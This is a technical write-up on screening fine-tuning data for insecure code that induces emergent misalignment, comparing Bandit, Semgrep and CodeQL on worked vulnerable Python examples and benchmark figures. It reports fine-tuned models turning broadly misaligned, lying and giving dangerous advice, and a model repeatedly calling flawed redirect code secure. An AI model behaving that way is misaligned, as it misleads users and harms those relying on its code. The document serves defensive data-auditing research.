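# Security scanners as a screen for insecure-code training data

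## What is the insecure-code data, and what would a screen have to do?

Developers adapt a large language model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, after its main training, on a smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with the replies they want. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant answers Python coding requests with insecure code. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they also praised Nazis, lied in reply to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears in a model after fine-tuning on narrow data that does not mention that behaviour.

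The effect replicates, though not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose on all six of its benchmarks, by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 on a general alignment test. It also cites a finding that insecure code produced no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. A developer who accidentally trained on such data might therefore not end up with a misaligned model, but would have to test the finished model to find out. It would be better to catch the data before training, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) lists auditing training datasets among its mitigations.

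A security scanner is the obvious cheap tool for auditing code. Scanners do static analysis, meaning they examine source code for flaws without running it. The three relevant here are Bandit, which checks Python for common insecure practices; Semgrep, which matches source code against a library of patterns; and CodeQL, which can also follow data as it moves through a program. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in generated code, describes pattern-based scanners as fast and deterministic, which are both useful qualities for checking a million training examples.

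A scanner looks for security flaws, but the person screening the data wants to prevent a broadly misaligned model. The flaws alone do not determine whether a model becomes misaligned. In Betley and colleagues' tests, the same code caused no broad misalignment when the users in the training data had asked for vulnerable examples. Nobody appears to have published a scan of the original insecure-code set, so any estimate of what a scanner would find there has to rest on other collections of insecure Python.

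### What the data looks like

An inducing dataset is a fine-tuning dataset that experimenters have shown to cause emergent misalignment. The most important one here is Betley and colleagues' insecure code, which several groups have since reused and described. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) use 6,000 insecure examples from it and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. According to Dubiński and colleagues, users in the insecure set never ask for insecure code, but the assistant always produces it and never warns them.

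Some users paste in an unfinished program with a comment marking where the missing code belongs, while others just describe what they need. Many of the programs seem to be small web applications, although the evidence is slightly indirect. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reuses the training data verbatim and describes the 100 coding prompts that the original study kept back for testing as mostly about web apps in Flask, a lightweight Python framework.

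*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) prints two of the training examples. In one, a user wants a profile form with fields for a bio, a location and a website. The reply is a Flask program that reads the fields and assembles the profile page as a formatted string. If nothing sanitizes the input first, a visitor can type a script into the bio field, and it will run in the browser of anyone who opens the profile. In the other, a user wants to copy a file under a new name. The reply copies the file and then sets the copy's permissions to 777, which isn't needed for the copying and lets every account on the machine read, alter and run the copy.

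Reddy and colleagues stress that no insecure example contains generally harmful content, and that filters that judge text by its content can struggle with such data. A scanner at least examines the code, which is where the vulnerability is.

Security specialists classify such flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard numbered list of software weakness types that the organisation MITRE maintains (*Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, 2026). The flaw in the profile form is cross-site scripting, CWE-79. *SWE-chat* (2026) ran Semgrep on code from real sessions with coding agents and found, among many other flaws, SQL injection (CWE-89), where an attacker's text reaches a database as part of a command, and OS command injection (CWE-78), where the text reaches the operating system in the same way. Bandit and CodeQL attach CWE numbers to their alerts, so a screener can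 see which types of flaw a scan has found.

### A flaw that looks like a safeguard

The file-permission example is crude, and a reviewer who knows what 777 means will stop at it. Other examples are much better disguised. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, print one in which a user wants a script to fetch alerts from New Relic, a monitoring service, through a webhook URL, that is, a web address by which one service passes notifications to another. The reply hinges on one line:

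```python
allowed_urls = re.compile(r"https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com")
```

The program then calls `match` to test each URL against this pattern, and fetches the URL only if it passes. The pattern is an allow-list of addresses the program may contact, and is evidently meant to accept only those under the company's own domain, such as `alerts.mycompany.com`. But the pattern is a regular expression, where a dot matches any single character unless it has a backslash in front of it. The pattern therefore accepts a run of letters, digits, underscores or hyphens, followed by any character, then "mycompany", any character again, and "com".

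So `evil-mycompany.com` passes, with "evil" in place of the subdomain and the hyphen in place of the dot. Anyone could register that domain, which has no connection with the company. An attacker who can influence the URL that the script receives can make it fetch data from a hostile server and process the response as genuine alerts. GitHub's *Incomplete regular expression for hostnames*, which documents the CodeQL rule for this mistake, gives `wwwXexample.com` as its hostile address and classifies the flaw under CWE-20, improper input validation.

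Escaping the dots would not fully fix the pattern. Python's `match` function tests only the beginning of a string, so `alerts.mycompany.com.attacker.net` would still match. The safe pattern on GitHub's page also prevents this by ending with a slash after the host name.

It is easy to see why a reader might miss all this. People read the dots in a domain name as dots. The line has the look of a security measure, and in fact it does turn away most wrong addresses. Every legitimate address gets through, so ordinary tests succeed. Nor does the reply contain a remark that might give the flaw away. (Li and colleagues also rewrote the example as spoken advice, and there the assistant dismisses the stricter pattern as needless fuss. That line is theirs and does not come from the original data.)

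### Four ways to count

How well a scanner does on such code depends on which of four measures is used, and papers on code security do not all report the same one. Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 programs, of which 200 are insecure, with the results below. The counts are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure programs | 80 | 120 | 200 |
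| Sound programs | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The flag rate is the share of programs on which the scanner raises at least one alert, whether or not the alert is right. Here it is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%. Recall is the share of insecure programs that the scanner flags, 80 out of 200, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, 80 out of 160, or 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound programs that the scanner flags, 80 out of 800, or 10%.

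Computing a flag rate takes only a scanner, but the other three figures also require knowing which programs are actually insecure. That takes a security oracle, which is an independent test such as expert labels, security tests, working exploits or a judge whose verdicts others have validated. Papers sometimes use terms that obscure this distinction. *SecDrift* (2026) reports a "vulnerability rate" but states that it is a flag rate from Bandit and Semgrep and does not establish that the code is exploitable.

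The oracle also has to be independent of the scanner. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) requires this of its benchmarks, but the choice of test programs can still favour a scanner. One of its benchmarks, RiskyPy, contains 73 Python tasks, each included only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a particular model's solution to it. Measuring the two tools' recall on RiskyPy would overstate it, because tasks on which neither tool flagged anything have already been removed.

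Precision has a complication of its own, in that it depends on how much insecure code the scanner meets. Write *p* for the share of programs that are insecure, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

flag rate = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The scanner in the table, where *r* is 40% and *f* is 10%, has a precision of 50% because a fifth of the programs are insecure. If only 1% of the programs were insecure, its precision would be below 4%, with about 25 sound programs flagged for every insecure one. If all the programs were insecure, every flagged program would be insecure and the flag rate would equal the recall. All or nearly all of the programs in the inducing dataset should be insecure.

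### Removing examples or raising an alarm

A screener could use these alerts as an example filter, which deletes each flagged example and allows training on the rest, or as a dataset alarm, which compares the whole dataset's flag rate with the rate expected from ordinary code and holds the dataset back if the difference is too large.

Researchers already filter training data with security scanners, though not to prevent emergent misalignment. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) ran Bandit over 113,811 entries of a Python training corpus and dropped the 6,965 it flagged, about 6%. The corpus was too large to validate by hand, so this flag rate doesn't show how many of the dropped entries were secure or how many insecure ones remained. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) scans a training set with Semgrep to find examples planted by an attacker, and acknowledges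 that static analysis cannot capture every form of poisoning.

A filter suits a collection with a few bad examples among many good ones. Reddy and colleagues have that situation in mind when they treat safety as a data selection problem, in which the examples responsible are found and removed before training. The inducing dataset on its own contains only insecure examples. Filtering it with the scanner from the table would remove 2,400 of the 6,000 examples and keep 3,600, so the model would still train only on insecure code, but on less of it.

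The same mediocre scanner would work very well as an alarm. It should flag about 80 of 200 examples drawn at random from the insecure set, and about 20 of 200 from a comparable set of sound code. The standard deviations of these counts are roughly 7 and 4, so a threshold of 45 flags would almost never mistake one set for the other. An alarm works as long as the two rates differ, even if the scanner misses most of the insecure examples and flags some of the sound ones, whereas a filter has to be right about each example.

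A measurement on the real data points the same way. Reddy and colleagues scored every insecure and every secure example by how closely its training signal resembled that of a misaligned model's harmful answers. For a Qwen model, a randomly chosen insecure example outscored a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time. That is a poor basis for deleting individual examples, but across 6,000 examples on each side a difference of this size is far beyond chance. (The method needs a model that has already gone wrong, so it could not itself have screened the data before the first training run.)

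Auditors who use language models instead of scanners also sometimes assess the dataset as a whole. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5 samples about 100 to 200 rows of a 1,000-row fine-tuning set and writes a single report on the set's problematic patterns and how common they are.

An alarm needs a baseline, a trustworthy figure for how often the scanner flags ordinary code of the same kind, and it works less well when somebody dilutes the bad data. If 5% of a code dataset is insecure and the rest is sound, the scanner from the table flags 11.5% of it, against 10% for a clean set. In a sample of 200, that is 23 flags instead of 20, a difference too small to notice. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked them to format their replies as Python strings. However, the other 95% of their mix was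 ordinary chat, so a screener who computed the flag rate over the code examples alone would have been measuring only insecure code.

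## How do Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL decide that code is insecure?

Whether a scanner flags insecure code more often than sound code, as a dataset alarm requires, depends on what it looks for. A short Flask program with an SQL injection flaw shows how Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL differ:

```python
@app.route("/users")
def find_users():
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
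    cursor = sqlite3.connect("app.db").cursor()
    cursor.execute(query)
    return jsonify(cursor.fetchall())
```

The program takes `name` from the visitor's web request and pastes it into the query between quotation marks. A visitor who sends `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user. The usual fix is to put a placeholder in the query and pass the name to `execute` separately, so the database never interprets it as SQL.

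### Bandit

Bandit scans Python code. According to PyCQA's *Bandit*, it builds an abstract syntax tree from each file and runs plugins on the tree's nodes. The tree represents the code's grammatical structure as a hierarchy. For example, `cursor.execute(query)` becomes a call node with one branch for the function and another for its argument.

A plugin is a short Python function that declares which kinds of node it applies to. The example in Bandit's *Test Plugins* applies to calls and returns an issue with high severity and high confidence if the called function's name contains `unsafe_load`. Severity is roughly how bad the flaw would be, and confidence is how likely the alert is to be right. The author chooses both levels when writing the plugin.

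The Flask program triggers rule B608, hardcoded_sql_expressions. According to Bandit's *B608*, the rule looks for strings that resemble SQL statements and are built from parts with an f-string (as here), a plus sign, the `%` operator or the `format` method. In Bandit's source code, the rule then checks whether the string is inside a call to `execute` or `executemany`. The alert has medium confidence if it is, and low confidence otherwise.

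Here the code assigns the f-string to `query` and passes that variable to `execute` two lines later, so B608 reports the issue with medium severity and low confidence. Moving the f-string directly into the `execute` call would raise the confidence to medium, although an attacker could exploit both versions in the same way.

B608 doesn't trace where `name` came from. It would raise the same alert if `name` were a constant the developer had typed in, or if the program had already checked it against a list of permitted values. Because it doesn't trace the value, it needs only the line that builds the query.

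Bandit's documentation lists 44 plugins, plus blacklists of particular calls and imports, though *PyFlow* (Gu, Yan and Yao, 2026) credits it with more than 500 checkers. One plugin, B103, checks for bad file permissions, the flaw in the file-copying example from the inducing dataset. Four plugins check for cross-site scripting, all of which concern template engines or functions that mark text as safe HTML. The profile form with the cross-site scripting flaw uses neither, since it builds its page as an ordinary formatted string.

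### Semgrep

Semgrep is short for "semantic grep", after the Unix tool grep, which searches files for text. In an example from Semgrep's own description, a search for the number 2 with grep finds only the character, while Semgrep also finds `y = x + 1` where `x` is 1. It can do this because it works out the values of constants as it scans the code, which its documentation calls constant propagation.

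A Semgrep rule is a short text file. One that catches the SQL flaw could look like this:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: formatted-query
    languages: [python]
    severity: WARNING
    message: A formatted string reaches execute()
    pattern: |
      $QUERY = f"..."
      ...
      $CURSOR.execute($QUERY)
```

Names that start with a dollar sign can stand for anything, but `$QUERY` must match the same thing in both places. The dots on their own line allow other statements in between. The pattern matches the Flask program, and Semgrep reports the message along with the line. The pattern would also match a formatted string built entirely from trusted values, as B608 would.

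A taint rule can be more exact. It has patterns for sources, where untrusted input enters a program, and for sinks, where the program does something security-sensitive. *SAGA* (Marquer, Bianculli and Briand, 2026) describes an injection flaw as external data reaching a sink from a source without proper sanitisation or validation. If a rule lists `request.args` as a source and the first argument of `execute` as a sink, Semgrep marks `name` as tainted, then `query` because it contains `name`, and raises an alert when `query` reaches `execute`. The repaired program passes the name in the second argument, so Semgrep raises no alert.

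Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview* describes taint tracking within a single function. Gu and colleagues class Semgrep with Bandit as a tool that works on the raw syntax tree without data flow, which fits Semgrep's plain patterns but not its taint tracking. Tracking across functions and files is a proprietary feature, which Semgrep demonstrates by comparing its results with those of the free Community Edition. Semgrep warns that the free edition will miss many real vulnerabilities because it lacks this feature.

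The restriction probably matters less for training examples than for large projects, because a small web program often reads a request and queries the database in the same function. It would still matter if the program passed `name` to a helper function that built the query. Semgrep also tends to raise extra alerts because, according to its *data flow overview*, it considers every potential path through the code, including paths the program could never take.

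### CodeQL

CodeQL extracts the program into a relational database, then runs queries on it, each written to find one kind of flaw. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* classes CodeQL as a more advanced analyser than Bandit and Semgrep because it performs taint analysis across functions.

Gu and colleagues explain taint analysis using a Flask program much like the one above. Their example uses their own tool, PyFlow, but the reasoning is the same. The user's input is tainted from the start. When the program inserts it into a query string, the string becomes tainted too. When the program passes that string to `execute`, the function's first parameter becomes tainted. Calling a sanitizer, an operation that makes the data safe, removes the taint.

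CodeQL treats this as a search for a path in a graph. Each node in the graph is a value at some point in the program, and an edge connects two nodes if data flows from one to the other. A query for SQL injection looks for a path from any source to any database call without a sanitizer along the way. In the Flask program, the path runs from `request.args` through `name` and `query` to `execute`, so the query should report it. If the program sent `name` through a helper function, the path would be longer but would still exist.

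This only works if CodeQL recognises both ends of the path. It must treat `request.args` as untrusted input and a `sqlite3` cursor as something that runs whatever SQL it receives. Marquer and colleagues point out that the code alone does not always show which functions are sources and sinks, and that a developer or security expert may have to identify them. *Static Analysis Guidance* cites a study of FlowDroid, a taint analyser for Android apps, in which fixed lists of sources and sinks led to both false alarms and missed flaws.

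Some CodeQL rules do not trace data at all. GitHub's rule for incomplete hostname patterns examines the regular expression itself.

### A webhook flagged for its timeout

The webhook example from the inducing dataset has exactly this mistake. The program below keeps its flawed pattern and adds the plainest possible function to fetch the alerts:

```python
allowed_urls = re.compile(r"https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com")

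def fetch_alerts(webhook_url):
    if not allowed_urls.match(webhook_url):
        raise ValueError("URL not allowed")
    return requests.get(webhook_url).json()
```

CodeQL's hostname rule should flag this code, because the dot before "mycompany" has no backslash. None of Bandit's listed plugins covers URL allow-lists or regular expressions. Semgrep would need a rule that checks the text of the regular expression, so the result depends on whether the rule set includes one.

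Bandit flags the program anyway, because `requests.get(webhook_url)` sets no timeout. Bandit's rule *B113* covers calls to the `requests` and `httpx` libraries that set no timeout, since the program can hang indefinitely if the server never answers. Bandit files the problem under CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption, and reports this call with medium severity and low confidence.

Now suppose a developer repairs the pattern by escaping the dots and ending it with a slash:

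```python
allowed_urls = re.compile(r"https://[\w-]+\.mycompany\.com/")
```

B113 also flags the repaired program, because the repair doesn't change the call to `requests.get`. If the developer instead left the pattern unchanged and wrote `requests.get(webhook_url, timeout=10)`, Bandit would report nothing, but the program would be just as easy to attack.

This complicates the counting. The original program is insecure and Bandit flags it, so it adds to Bandit's recall, at least if the person counting only checks whether each program has an alert. An example filter would delete it, which is the right result for the wrong reason. It would be no use to a dataset alarm, though, because the timeout rule fires on both versions. (If the full program in the dataset does set a timeout, B113 stays silent on it.)

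Semgrep may also flag requests that have no timeout. GitLab's *Improve python/request-without-timeout rules to catch unresolved variables* revises a version of Bandit's timeout rule in GitLab's rule set for Semgrep. A screener who loaded that set would get a timeout alert from both tools, and might take their agreement as a sign that the alert mattered.

### A route that anyone can call

The last program deletes a user's account:

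```python
@app.route("/users/<int:user_id>/delete", methods=["POST"])
def delete_user(user_id):
    with sqlite3.connect("app.db") as db:
        db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
    return "", 204
```

The SQL is safe from injection because the query has a placeholder, the program passes the number separately, and Flask accepts only an integer in that part of the URL. But the program never checks who sent the request, so anyone who can reach the server can delete any account.

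No Bandit plugin in the list covers missing authorization checks. B608 finds no match because the program doesn't assemble its query from parts. According to *Static Analysis Guidance*, pattern rules cannot detect missing authorization checks. CodeQL's SQL injection query finds that a visitor's number reaches a database call, but only as the second argument, where it can't change the SQL. A company could write its own rule to flag every route that lacks the company's usual login decorator. That would work on code that follows the company's conventions, but an arbitrary training set has no such conventions, and many routes are public on purpose.

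| Program | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL query from a formatted string | B608 | Fires if a loaded rule covers formatted queries | SQL injection query fires |
| Webhook allow-list | B113, for the missing timeout | Silent on the pattern unless a rule examines it; some rule sets flag the timeout | Hostname rule fires |
| Route with no authorization check | None | None, short of a custom rule | No path to report |

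### Fragments and missing context

All three programs are tidier than much training data. When a user pastes in an unfinished program, the reply may contain only the missing part. If that part belongs inside a function, it usually starts with an indented line, and Python can't parse a file that starts this way.

Bandit depends on Python's own parser. According to Bandit's documentation, this parser accepts only code that is valid for the version of Python running it, so old Python 2 code fails. Bandit's source code shows that it keeps a list of skipped files and the reason for each. A screener should check that list, because a skipped file has no alerts and otherwise looks the same as a clean one.

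*Static Analysis Guidance* tested several repair methods, including one that has a model propose several fixes and keeps the one with the fewest alerts. A fix that didn't parse would have had no alerts and been selected, so the researchers discarded such fixes.

About 1.8% of the model-written programs in *SecDrift* (roughly 75) had invalid syntax, and neither Bandit nor Semgrep flagged any of them. If the two tools had flagged these programs at the same rate as the whole collection, they would have flagged about nine. CodeQL has to parse source code to fill the database its queries search, so the queries have little or nothing to search when it cannot parse a fragment.

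A fragment that does parse may still lack the code that makes it dangerous. Suppose the reply to a request for a user search is only this:

```python
def find_users(cursor, name):
    query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

Bandit still raises the B608 alert, and the Semgrep pattern still matches. But a taint rule, in Semgrep or CodeQL, no longer has a source, because `name` is just a parameter and nothing shows that it comes from a web request. CodeQL may also miss the sink, because nothing shows that `cursor` belongs to a database. CodeQL analyzes code most deeply of the three, so it loses the most when context is missing, and its advantage on complete projects may not carry over to short completions.

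Missing modules cause a similar problem. None of these tools runs the code, so a missing package does not crash the scan. Bandit and a plain Semgrep pattern can work from the names in the text. But a taint tracker has no function body to follow if the program gets its database cursor from a user-written module that isn't in the training example. A popular library such as Flask is less of a problem if the tool has its own description of what the library's functions do.

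Scanning the user's template and the assistant's completion as one program should often help. If the template reads `name` from `request.args` and the completion builds the query, only the joined program contains the whole path from input to query. The screener inserts the completion where the template's comment marks the gap, adjusts the indentation, and checks that the result parses. If the completion repeats the whole program, as some do, the screener should scan it alone, since inserting it would duplicate the code.

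Joining the completion to its template also brings in the template's own flaws. If the template ends by starting Flask in debug mode, for example, Bandit's rule B201 would flag every completion, even if the assistant's own code was secure. Alerts include line numbers, so the screener can keep only those on lines the assistant wrote. For a taint alert, the relevant line is usually the one with the sink.

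Requests that only describe what the user needs contain no template to join. A screener could write taint rules that treat every function parameter as untrusted. These rules would restore the alert on the fragment above, but they would also raise more alerts on sound code.

By default, Bandit skips lines that developers have marked with the comment `# nosec` to silence an alert. In training data, the author of the flaw may also have written the comment, so the screen should check those lines too. According to Bandit's manual, the `--ignore-nosec` option does this.

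### Rule sets and thresholds

By default Bandit runs all its tests and reports issues at every level. The option `-l` sets a minimum severity and `-i` a minimum confidence, and repeating the letter raises the minimum, so that `-ll` means medium severity or higher. These settings matter a great deal for the programs above:

| Bandit setting | Formatted query in a variable | Formatted query inside `execute` | Request without a timeout |
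|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| `-ll` (medium severity or higher) | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| `-ii` (medium confidence or higher) | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| `-lll` (high severity only) | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

Raising the confidence threshold removes the irrelevant timeout alert, but it also removes the correct alert on the Flask program, only because the developer stored the query in a variable before using it. *Static Analysis Guidance* ran Bandit with medium thresholds for severity and confidence. With those settings, Bandit would report nothing on the three full programs.

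Papers do not always make their scanner settings clear. *SecDrift* describes its Bandit setting as a low confidence threshold, but the option it gives appears to be `-ll`, which the manual defines as a minimum severity of medium. The two settings can give different flag rates on the same code.

Semgrep's results depend even more on configuration, because its rules are separate from the program that applies them. *Static Analysis Guidance* used the p/security-audit set, which had 225 rules, and kept only warning-level and error-level alerts. It also froze its copy of the rules so that later changes to the published set couldn't alter the results. *SecDrift* used Semgrep's "auto" set instead. The percentage of a dataset that Semgrep flagged is therefore hard to interpret without the name and date of the rule set.

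Running two scanners also means choosing how to combine their results. *SecDrift* counted a program as flagged if either tool reported anything, which gave 515 flagged programs. Both tools flagged 363 of these, and Bandit alone flagged the other 152. Counting only programs that both tools flagged would have cut the flag rate by about 30%, while running Bandit without Semgrep would have left it unchanged.

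A scanner's results also depend on its version. Bandit added its timeout rule in version 1.7.5, so an older version would not flag the webhook program. In 1.7.5, the rule sometimes flagged requests that did set a timeout. A user reported one with `timeout=60 * 3` on Bandit's issue tracker, where the advice was to skip the test if it produced too many false positives. Versions from 1.7.10 also check `httpx` calls, so upgrading alone could add a flag to a program that uses that library.

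A rule that fires equally often on insecure and sound code weakens a dataset alarm. In the earlier invented example, a scanner flags 40% of insecure programs and 10% of sound ones. Adding a rule that fires on half of all programs, insecure or not, would raise those rates to 70% and 55%. In samples of 200 programs, the gap would shrink from 60 flags to 30, and the random variation in the lower count would grow.

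Bandit accepts a list of tests to leave out, so skipping such a rule is easy. Knowing which rules to skip is harder. The screener can find out by running the same scanner version with the same rules and thresholds on a trusted collection of comparable code, then counting the alerts for each rule. In the invented example, the added rule would stand out because it would fire on half the programs in both collections.

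## How much insecure Python do scanners catch, and how much sound code do they flag?

Testing a scanner on pairs of programs, one insecure and the other a copy with the flaw repaired, measures both its recall and its false-positive rate. A scanner that detects the flaw will flag only the insecure version, while one that is triggered by something else in the code, such as the missing timeout in the webhook program, will flag both.

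Liu, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind in *An Empirical Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Python*, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026. Gu and colleagues then used the benchmark to compare their tool, PyFlow, with eight others, including Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep. They ran the other tools with default settings, which they admit may understate what those tools can do.

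### Insecure programs and their repaired twins

One part of the benchmark is synthetic. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 120 insecure programs, each at least 80 lines long with a single known flaw, and people then repaired each one by hand. The programs cover six types of flaw, with 20 programs for each. Three of the types, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and command injection, have already come up. The others are code injection, where a program runs an attacker's text as code; path traversal, where a file name from an attacker leads outside the intended folder; and unsafe deserialization, where rebuilding a stored object from an attacker's data can run the attacker's commands.

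On these programs, Bandit had a recall of 40.0%, CodeQL 40.8% and Semgrep 65.8%. Gu and colleagues report precision instead of false-positive rates, but the latter can be calculated from recall and precision. Bandit found 48 of the 120 flaws with a precision of 70.6%, so it flagged 68 programs in total, including 20 of the 120 repaired ones. That is a false-positive rate of about 17%. The same calculation gives 9 repaired programs for CodeQL (7.5%) and 16 for Semgrep (about 13%).

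Bandit and CodeQL found almost the same number of flaws, but CodeQL flagged fewer than half as many repaired programs. This fits how they work, since CodeQL's taint analysis can detect when a repair has made the input safe, while Bandit doesn't trace the input at all. Semgrep found far more flaws than either. Its lead is too large to be chance in a sample of 120, but the difference between its 16 false alarms and Bandit's 20 could well be chance.

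A less familiar tool did something that none of these three managed. Dlint, a small security checker that matches fixed patterns, found 59 of the 120 flaws and flagged none of the repaired programs. PyFlow found the most, 103, and flagged 20 repaired programs. (Its developers ran the comparison, so the figures for the other tools are the more useful ones here.)

Half of the programs in this benchmark were insecure, which inflates the precision figures. If only 5% were insecure, CodeQL's precision would fall from 84.5% to about 22%, even with the same recall and false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is therefore the better figure to apply to a training set.

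An alert on an insecure program counts as a hit only if it names the right type of flaw and falls in the function that contains it. Under this rule, Bandit would get no credit for its timeout alert on the webhook program. The rule is right for testing whether a scanner detects a flaw, but a screener who counted every flagged file in this benchmark would probably get higher numbers than these for both the insecure and the repaired programs.

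### Flaws from real projects

The rest of the benchmark comes from 62 popular open-source Python projects and contains 108 flaws listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of security flaws in released software. It also includes the patched version of the project for 98 of these flaws.

All three scanners did worse here. Recall fell to 27.8% for Bandit, 31.8% for CodeQL and 40.7% for Semgrep. False-positive rates also rose. By the same arithmetic as before, Bandit flagged about 20 of the 98 patched versions, CodeQL about 13 and Semgrep about 23. Dlint, which had no false positives before, flagged about 11 patched versions and found 27% of the flaws.

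Bandit was the worst at distinguishing vulnerable code from patched code. It flagged 28% of the vulnerable versions and 20% of the patched ones, and with about 100 programs in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. For CodeQL and Semgrep, the difference was between 17 and 19 percentage points.

PyFlow, the best tool, found only 48.1% of the flaws. It ran out of time on 45 of the 206 project versions under a ten-minute limit, so size is clearly part of the difficulty, and training examples are much smaller. Selection may also lower the measured recall, because a flaw usually gets a CVE number only after a project's developers have missed it and included it in a release. If those developers run scanners themselves, the flaws that scanners find easily will be rare in the CVE catalogue. The inducing dataset had no such filter. The synthetic programs could instead overstate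 recall, and Gu and colleagues caution that they may not reflect the full range of difficulties in production code.

The benchmark also covers only six types of flaw. One of them, cross-site scripting, appears in the inducing dataset's profile form, but the file permissions and the webhook's hostname pattern belong to other types. Marquer and colleagues' own collection of 108 flaws in Python packages (the matching number is a coincidence) spans 37 types, and by their breakdown only 27 of the flaws belong to the benchmark's six. Improper input validation, under which GitHub classifies the webhook's mistake, accounts for 14 and ties with cross-site scripting as the most common type. The 40% to 66% recall on synthetic programs therefore applies to types of flaw that scanner developers have long concentrated on, and is weak evidence of how well scanners catch many other flaws in Python code.

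### Scanners against human reviewers

Both parts of that benchmark start from a known flaw. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, instead had GPT-4o write code without asking it for flaws, and then had people decide which programs were insecure. The model produced 1,080 samples, ten for each of 108 coding tasks, and each task was designed to test for one type of flaw. The model criticised and revised its own code before submitting it.

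One trained reviewer examined all 1,080 samples, checking each for the flaw its task tested for. Another independently checked one sample from each task. Their agreement was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They judged 39% of the samples vulnerable and 61% secure.

Against these labels, CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67. Semgrep had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.52, so it found more of the vulnerable samples but was wrong almost as often as it was right. Firouzi and Ghafari also report that Semgrep flagged 40% of all the samples and CodeQL 20%. That is enough to find the false-positive rates, by rearranging the flag-rate formula from earlier. For Semgrep:

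*f* = (flag rate − *pr*) / (1 − *p*) = (0.40 − 0.39 × 0.54) / 0.61 ≈ 0.31

Semgrep flagged nearly a third of the samples that reviewers had called secure, and CodeQL flagged about 11%.

Looking only at totals, one would never guess that Semgrep did this badly. It classified 60% of the samples as secure, and the reviewers classified 61% as secure. The approximate counts behind those percentages are quite different:

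| Reviewers' verdict | Semgrep flagged | Semgrep did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 227 | 194 | 421 |
| Secure | 205 | 454 | 659 |
| Total | 432 | 648 | 1,080 |

Semgrep missed 194 vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 205 secure ones. These errors nearly cancel, so its estimate of the share of vulnerable code is about right, even though it misclassified more than a third of the samples. The errors would no longer cancel with a different mix of secure and vulnerable samples.

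Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine papers from 2025 on secure code generation. Eight used static analysis tools to evaluate the code, and four of those eight included no manual inspection. Such a paper can report a plausible overall rate of insecure code without having identified which programs are insecure.

Firouzi and Ghafari report that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's matched the reviewers' labels. Their recall and precision figures imply about 63% for Semgrep, which is close, but about 68% for CodeQL. The recall and precision figures are probably more reliable than the stated 61%, because they are also consistent with CodeQL flagging 20% of samples. Neither set of match rates is impressive, because a tool that called every sample secure would match the reviewers 61% of the time without finding any flaws.

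The reviewers' labels also cover only the flaw that each task was testing for, so a sample labelled secure may contain a flaw of another type. Firouzi and Ghafari found that both tools often reported other types of flaw, but they did not check whether those reports were correct. Some of Semgrep's 205 false alarms could therefore be correct, which would make 31% an overestimate. The ten samples for each task also tend to resemble one another, so the study's estimates are less precise than they would be with 1,080 unrelated programs.

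One of their examples is very similar to the webhook program. GPT-4o wrote code that uses a regular expression to restrict redirects to `example.com` but never checks the host name it extracts from the URL. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may get through, and a browser would go to `evil.com` because it treats everything before the @ sign as a user name. GPT-4o repeatedly offered this code as secure, and the static analysis tools didn't flag it.

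### Combining two scanners

When Firouzi and Ghafari counted a sample as flagged only if both CodeQL and Semgrep flagged it, precision rose to 0.76 and recall fell to 0.30. The implied false-positive rate is about 6%.

Running CodeQL after Semgrep adds little, because Semgrep had already flagged nearly all of the vulnerable samples that CodeQL found. CodeQL alone had a recall of 34%. Counting a sample when either tool flags it would give a recall of 58%, only four points more than Semgrep alone, and a false-positive rate of about 36%.

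To filter out as much vulnerable code as possible, someone who doesn't mind losing a third of the sound code would delete every example that either tool flags. For an alarm on a whole dataset, the gap between recall and the false-positive rate matters most, and it is about 23 percentage points for CodeQL, 23 for Semgrep and 24 when both must agree. Requiring both is slightly better for an alarm because it flags less sound code, and the number of those flags varies less from one sample to the next.

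### When any alert counts

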